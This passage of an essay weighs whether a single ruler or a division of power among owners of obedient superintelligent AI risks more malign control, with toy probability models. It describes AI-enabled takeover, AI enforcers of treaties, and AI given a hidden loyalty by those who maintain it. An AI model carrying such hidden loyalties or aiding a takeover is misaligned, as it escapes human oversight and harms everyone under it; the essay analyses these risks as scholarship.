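The writer who expects secure rulers to become kinder also fears that a wide division of power would collapse and leave the most ruthless person in charge. His argument, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, starts with AI systems that follow their owners' orders and can design better AI. If many people own such systems, any of them can tell theirs to hide, build factories that copy themselves, make itself more intelligent and invent weapons until it finds one that will work. The factories could be underground or, if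 that were too risky, far from Earth. This growth speeds up over time, so whoever starts first may get a lead that nobody else can close.

He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others although everyone would be better off if nobody did. People who play such a game repeatedly can learn to cooperate, because they can punish a betrayal in the next round, but a successful takeover leaves no next round. Decent people would also be slow to risk mass destruction, so the first to attack would probably be one of the worst. He thinks a few governments, each with its own superintelligent AI, might coexist for a while, as the nine nuclear powers have so far, but not indefinitely.

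A commenter on the post saw a contradiction. If the first attack wins, decent people who get the technology first can win too, and can stop anyone else from building it. If that is too hard for them, it should also be too hard for a villain. The author replied that a takeover might be possible but bloody, so decent people might put it off until someone worse had acted. In a later edit, he said he expected the first group with such AI to attempt a takeover, even at some risk, before the technology spread, in which case power would never be widely divided.

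Like other violent contests, this race would favour callous people more than malign ones, with fanatics as a partial exception.

### Can defences keep up?

His opponent in the debate thinks the technology needed to take over the world keeps advancing, because everyone else's technology improves too. One person's AI can find a cure for a virus that another person's AI designed in a basement. Police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone, and a national security agency's AI can stop a cyberattack. Bigger weapons are easier to detect. When a commenter objected that weapons of mass destruction keep getting easier to build, he answered that only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons today, and that such countries have always been able to kill huge numbers of people, as the Mongols did.

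The reply is that defence has to work in every domain, because an attacker needs only one gap. If there were twenty kinds of weapon and defenders had an independent 95% chance of stopping each, they would have only about a 36% chance of stopping all twenty. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* adds that an attacker can release two pandemics at once for far less than it costs a country to prepare for several. An attacker can also get around an expensive missile shield by putting the bomb in a shipping container.

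These are good reasons to fear a catastrophe but weaker reasons to expect a takeover. A person in a basement may be able to kill most of humanity and still have no way to rule the survivors. A critic in the essay's comments similarly thinks a handful of people may be able to hurt the strongest powers but will never be able to defeat them. An empty universe scores zero on the scale used here, so only weapons that let someone conquer or blackmail the others raise expected malign control.

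A government with a thousand times as much computing hardware as a terrorist cell would probably invent most weapons first and could prepare defences against them. But it could also use that advantage to conquer everyone else whenever it liked. The argument that defences will keep up is therefore most convincing for small attackers, and it depends on there being a few power-holders too strong for anyone smaller to stop.

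In a divided future, one power-holder might come to dominate the others without fighting. *How to make the future better* estimates that whoever first claimed the solar system's unowned resources could gain perhaps a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and could then outgrow all rivals.

### Guarding the weapons can concentrate power

One way to prevent a struggle is to let very few people have the dangerous technology. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* expects the American and Chinese governments to nationalise the leading AI laboratories. They might then take over the AI supply chain and let everyone else use only systems that refuse to help with weapons. The essay concedes that the rest of humanity would be at the mercy of two governments. Its author hopes that a few altruists among the powerful could protect everyone else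 by threatening to retaliate with the same weapons. He cites North Korea as a precedent, because its nuclear weapons deter a far stronger United States.

The critic in the comments finds this example horrifying. North Korea's rulers can threaten outsiders, but its people have no way to threaten their rulers. He thinks democracy exists largely because firearms let a peasant kill a knight, so he wants the power to do harm to be spread widely.

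Neither of them is writing about sadists, but a deterrent would be just as useful to a sadist. A malign power-holder who can destroy his neighbours can torture anyone in his own territory without much fear of invasion. Mutual deterrence may therefore prevent a collapse while making the malign share, *s*, harder to reduce.

Rivals could instead agree on how to divide power and promise not to fight. Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* why such promises are fragile. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they give it 60% of what they are disputing. That share makes the first country stronger, so it can demand more. The parties could leave valuable deposits that they would lose by cheating, or jointly build robots that enforce the treaty. But each would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the robots. Entrants in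 a 2015 programming contest had to write warhead-inspection software that looked honest to expert judges but wasn't. The winning program could pass an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

### What a collapse would cost

Let *c* be the chance that a divided future collapses into a singleton, and *v* the chance that the victor is malign. If a collapse comes early and lasts, expected malign control is:

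(1 − *c*)*s* + *cv*

With a malign share of 1%, a 20% chance of collapse and a 10% chance that the victor is malign, expected malign control is 0.8% + 2% = 2.8%, most of it from the possible collapse. The table keeps *s* at 1% and varies the other two quantities.

| Chance of collapse | Victor malign 3% of the time | 10% of the time | 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
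| 20% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 5.5% | 15.5% |

The result always lies between *s* and *v*. So if a division starts with less expected malign control than a singleton, a collapse can reverse the ranking only if it produces worse rulers than the process that would otherwise have chosen the singleton. It's hard to see why the victor of a later war should be much worse than somebody who seized power by force. But if the alternative is the winner of a peaceful contest, with a 3% chance of being malign, a reversal is a real danger. With *v* at 10%, division then loses its advantage once the chance of collapse is above about 22%.

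Small risks also add up. A 1% chance of collapse per century comes to 63% over ten thousand years and nearly 100% over a hundred thousand. To keep the total below 10% for a million years, the risk would have to stay at or below about 1 in 95,000 per century. No balance of power has ever been that reliable. A late collapse does less damage, though. In the example that gave 2.8%, expected malign control would be 1.9% if any collapse came only after people had used half of the future's resources.

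### Could distance keep the peace?

A division might last if defence became so strong that nobody could conquer anyone else. Assadi cites the Andaman Islanders as a possible precedent. Farming peoples displaced hunter-gatherers across most of the world's good land, but the islanders could keep their way of life, however weak they were, until ships could reach them. Space might protect settlers in the same way. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely. Assadi considers it unclear whether technology will ultimately favour attack or defence. One commenter in an online discussion of space settlement guesses there is about an 80% chance that defence will have the advantage in most respects.

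Groups would have a long time to compete before the galaxies separate. Assadi suggests that they might compete hard at first and turn to what they value once they are safe. A patient sadist could do the same, putting off torture until then. Torture uses resources that a rival could spend on growth, so fierce competition may hold back people who indulge in it early, but strong defences would remove that pressure.

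Strong defences would also not stop peaceful settlers from turning cruel. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) expects cultures to drift apart across billions of galaxies. It argues that some star systems will, with statistical inevitability, go badly wrong, perhaps by causing astronomical suffering, and warns that the others might be unable to intervene.

How much this drift matters depends on whether cruel societies recover. Suppose that in every million years, one benign star system in a thousand turns malign and one malign system in ten turns benign again. The share of malign systems settles at about 1%. If malign systems never recover, a share that starts at 1% reaches about 64% after a billion years. A lone ruler with the same chance of turning malign, and no chance of recovering, would have about a 64% chance of being malign by then. Drift alone therefore favors neither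 arrangement, unless people are better at preventing or reversing it in one of them.

### How a good ruler's regime could turn malign

A singleton with a benign first ruler needs a similar correction. If *p* is the initial chance that the ruler is malign, and *t* is the chance that a benign singleton later turns malign, the total is:

*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*

If the initial chance is 2% and the later chance is 3%, the combined chance is about 4.9%. A division with an *s* of 1% and a *v* of 10% would then have less expected malign control than the singleton unless its chance of collapse were above about 44%. If the singleton were certain to remain as it began, that threshold would fall to 11%. A late change in the singleton, like a late collapse, would affect less of the future.

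A regime can change character when one ruler succeeds another. Suppose each benign ruler has a 3% chance of being followed by a malign one, and a malign ruler, once installed, stays in power forever. A regime that begins with a 2% chance of being malign is then more likely than not to have become malign after 23 successions. If malign rulers also died and decent people sometimes succeeded them, the probability of malign rule would level off.

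AI might do away with succession. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a scenario in which Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI that closely imitated him. He could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A kind ruler could use the same technology to prevent a cruel heir from taking over. The technology would lower *t* for kind rulers, but people could no longer hope to outlive a malign one.

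An immortal ruler can still change his mind. People disagree about whether long, secure power would improve or corrupt him, and he might eventually adopt a cruel creed or grow tired of the people he once cared for. Forethought thinks future people may be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A ruler who worried about becoming cruel could then make himself permanently unable to want anyone's suffering, but a zealot could use the same ability to make his hatred permanent. Nobody else could make a ruler choose the first kind of change.

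His staff are also a danger. Whoever builds or maintains the AI that protects him might give it a hidden loyalty, and the warhead-checking contest is a reminder that experts can read a program and miss what is wrong with it. An aide who took over this way would have done so by betrayal, which gives little reason to trust the new ruler.

The AI may also fail without anyone intending it. One commenter on the obedient-AI debate imagines a dictator who orders his AI to modify itself to make his power more secure, and the change damages whatever had made it treat people decently. This could be a disaster for everyone, including the dictator. But a faulty AI is more likely to be indifferent to suffering than to want it, so most such failures shouldn't count towards *t*, even though they matter a great deal to the choice as a whole.

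Together, these routes might well come to more than 3%, or to much less if the first ruler took precautions that worked. There is no record to estimate from. The only safe conclusion about *t* is that comparing a division that may collapse with a ruler who stays good forever unfairly favors the ruler.

### Could AI make either arrangement permanent?

AI could remove the usual reasons regimes end. Forethought describes how a dominant power might then preserve a constitution. The power would train an AI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, give that AI authority over the military and police robots, and store copies in many places. If officials were unsure whether the enforcers had drifted from the original AI, they could reload the original and ask it. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

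Two rival powers could protect a treaty in the same way, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it. Such a treaty is probably the best hope for a lasting division, since it doesn't depend on defence beating attack in every domain. It would reduce *c* without putting one person in charge of everything. But a treaty that guaranteed each party's territory forever would also protect a malign party, unless it banned cruelty from the start.

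Forethought's proposal would extend this to other stars. Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent enforcer that would have overwhelming force in the new colony but uphold only a few rules, including respect for other people's property. It would prevent the colony from launching a conquest or sending out a probe without a copy of the nightwatchman. Otherwise the settlers would govern themselves.

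A bug in such a system could be catastrophic, and choosing between one design and many raises the original problem again. Suppose any one design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If all colonies use the same design, there is a 1% chance that every enforcer is faulty. If they use a hundred independent designs equally often, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is faulty, but on average only 1% of the colonies are affected. Using many designs is safer if the other colonies can contain a rogue one, but much more dangerous if a single colony can ruin everybody. Forethought recognises this trade-off, and would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the enforcers would stick to their narrow task.

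A lasting arrangement is valuable only if people get the important things right first. Bryan Caplan, quoted by Assadi, argues that the elite of a global totalitarian state would have no outside world from which to learn that a better way of life was possible, and could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Their subjects might not object either. Forethought expects rulers to be able to design most new minds, so a dictator could fill the world with beings who sincerely approve of him.

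A benign ruler could correct a mistake everywhere at once, if he noticed it and cared, but nobody could correct a malign ruler. In a divided future, outsiders might still rescue the victims. If the rescue came after a tenth of the future's resources had been used, malign power-holders with 1% of those resources would do only as much damage as if they had kept 0.1% permanently. But strong defences could keep the rescuers out. A treaty could allow for rescue by letting a large majority add new prohibitions later, which the enforcers in every territory would apply. If prohibitions were too easy to add, though, an ambitious faction could rewrite the rules and take over.

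The two arrangements also differ in how easily people can leave them. If a division of power is failing, the power-holders can still agree to merge under a ruler or joint government they trust, as long as they act before a war starts. A benign ruler who comes to doubt himself or his heirs can divide his power, but a malign ruler has no reason to.
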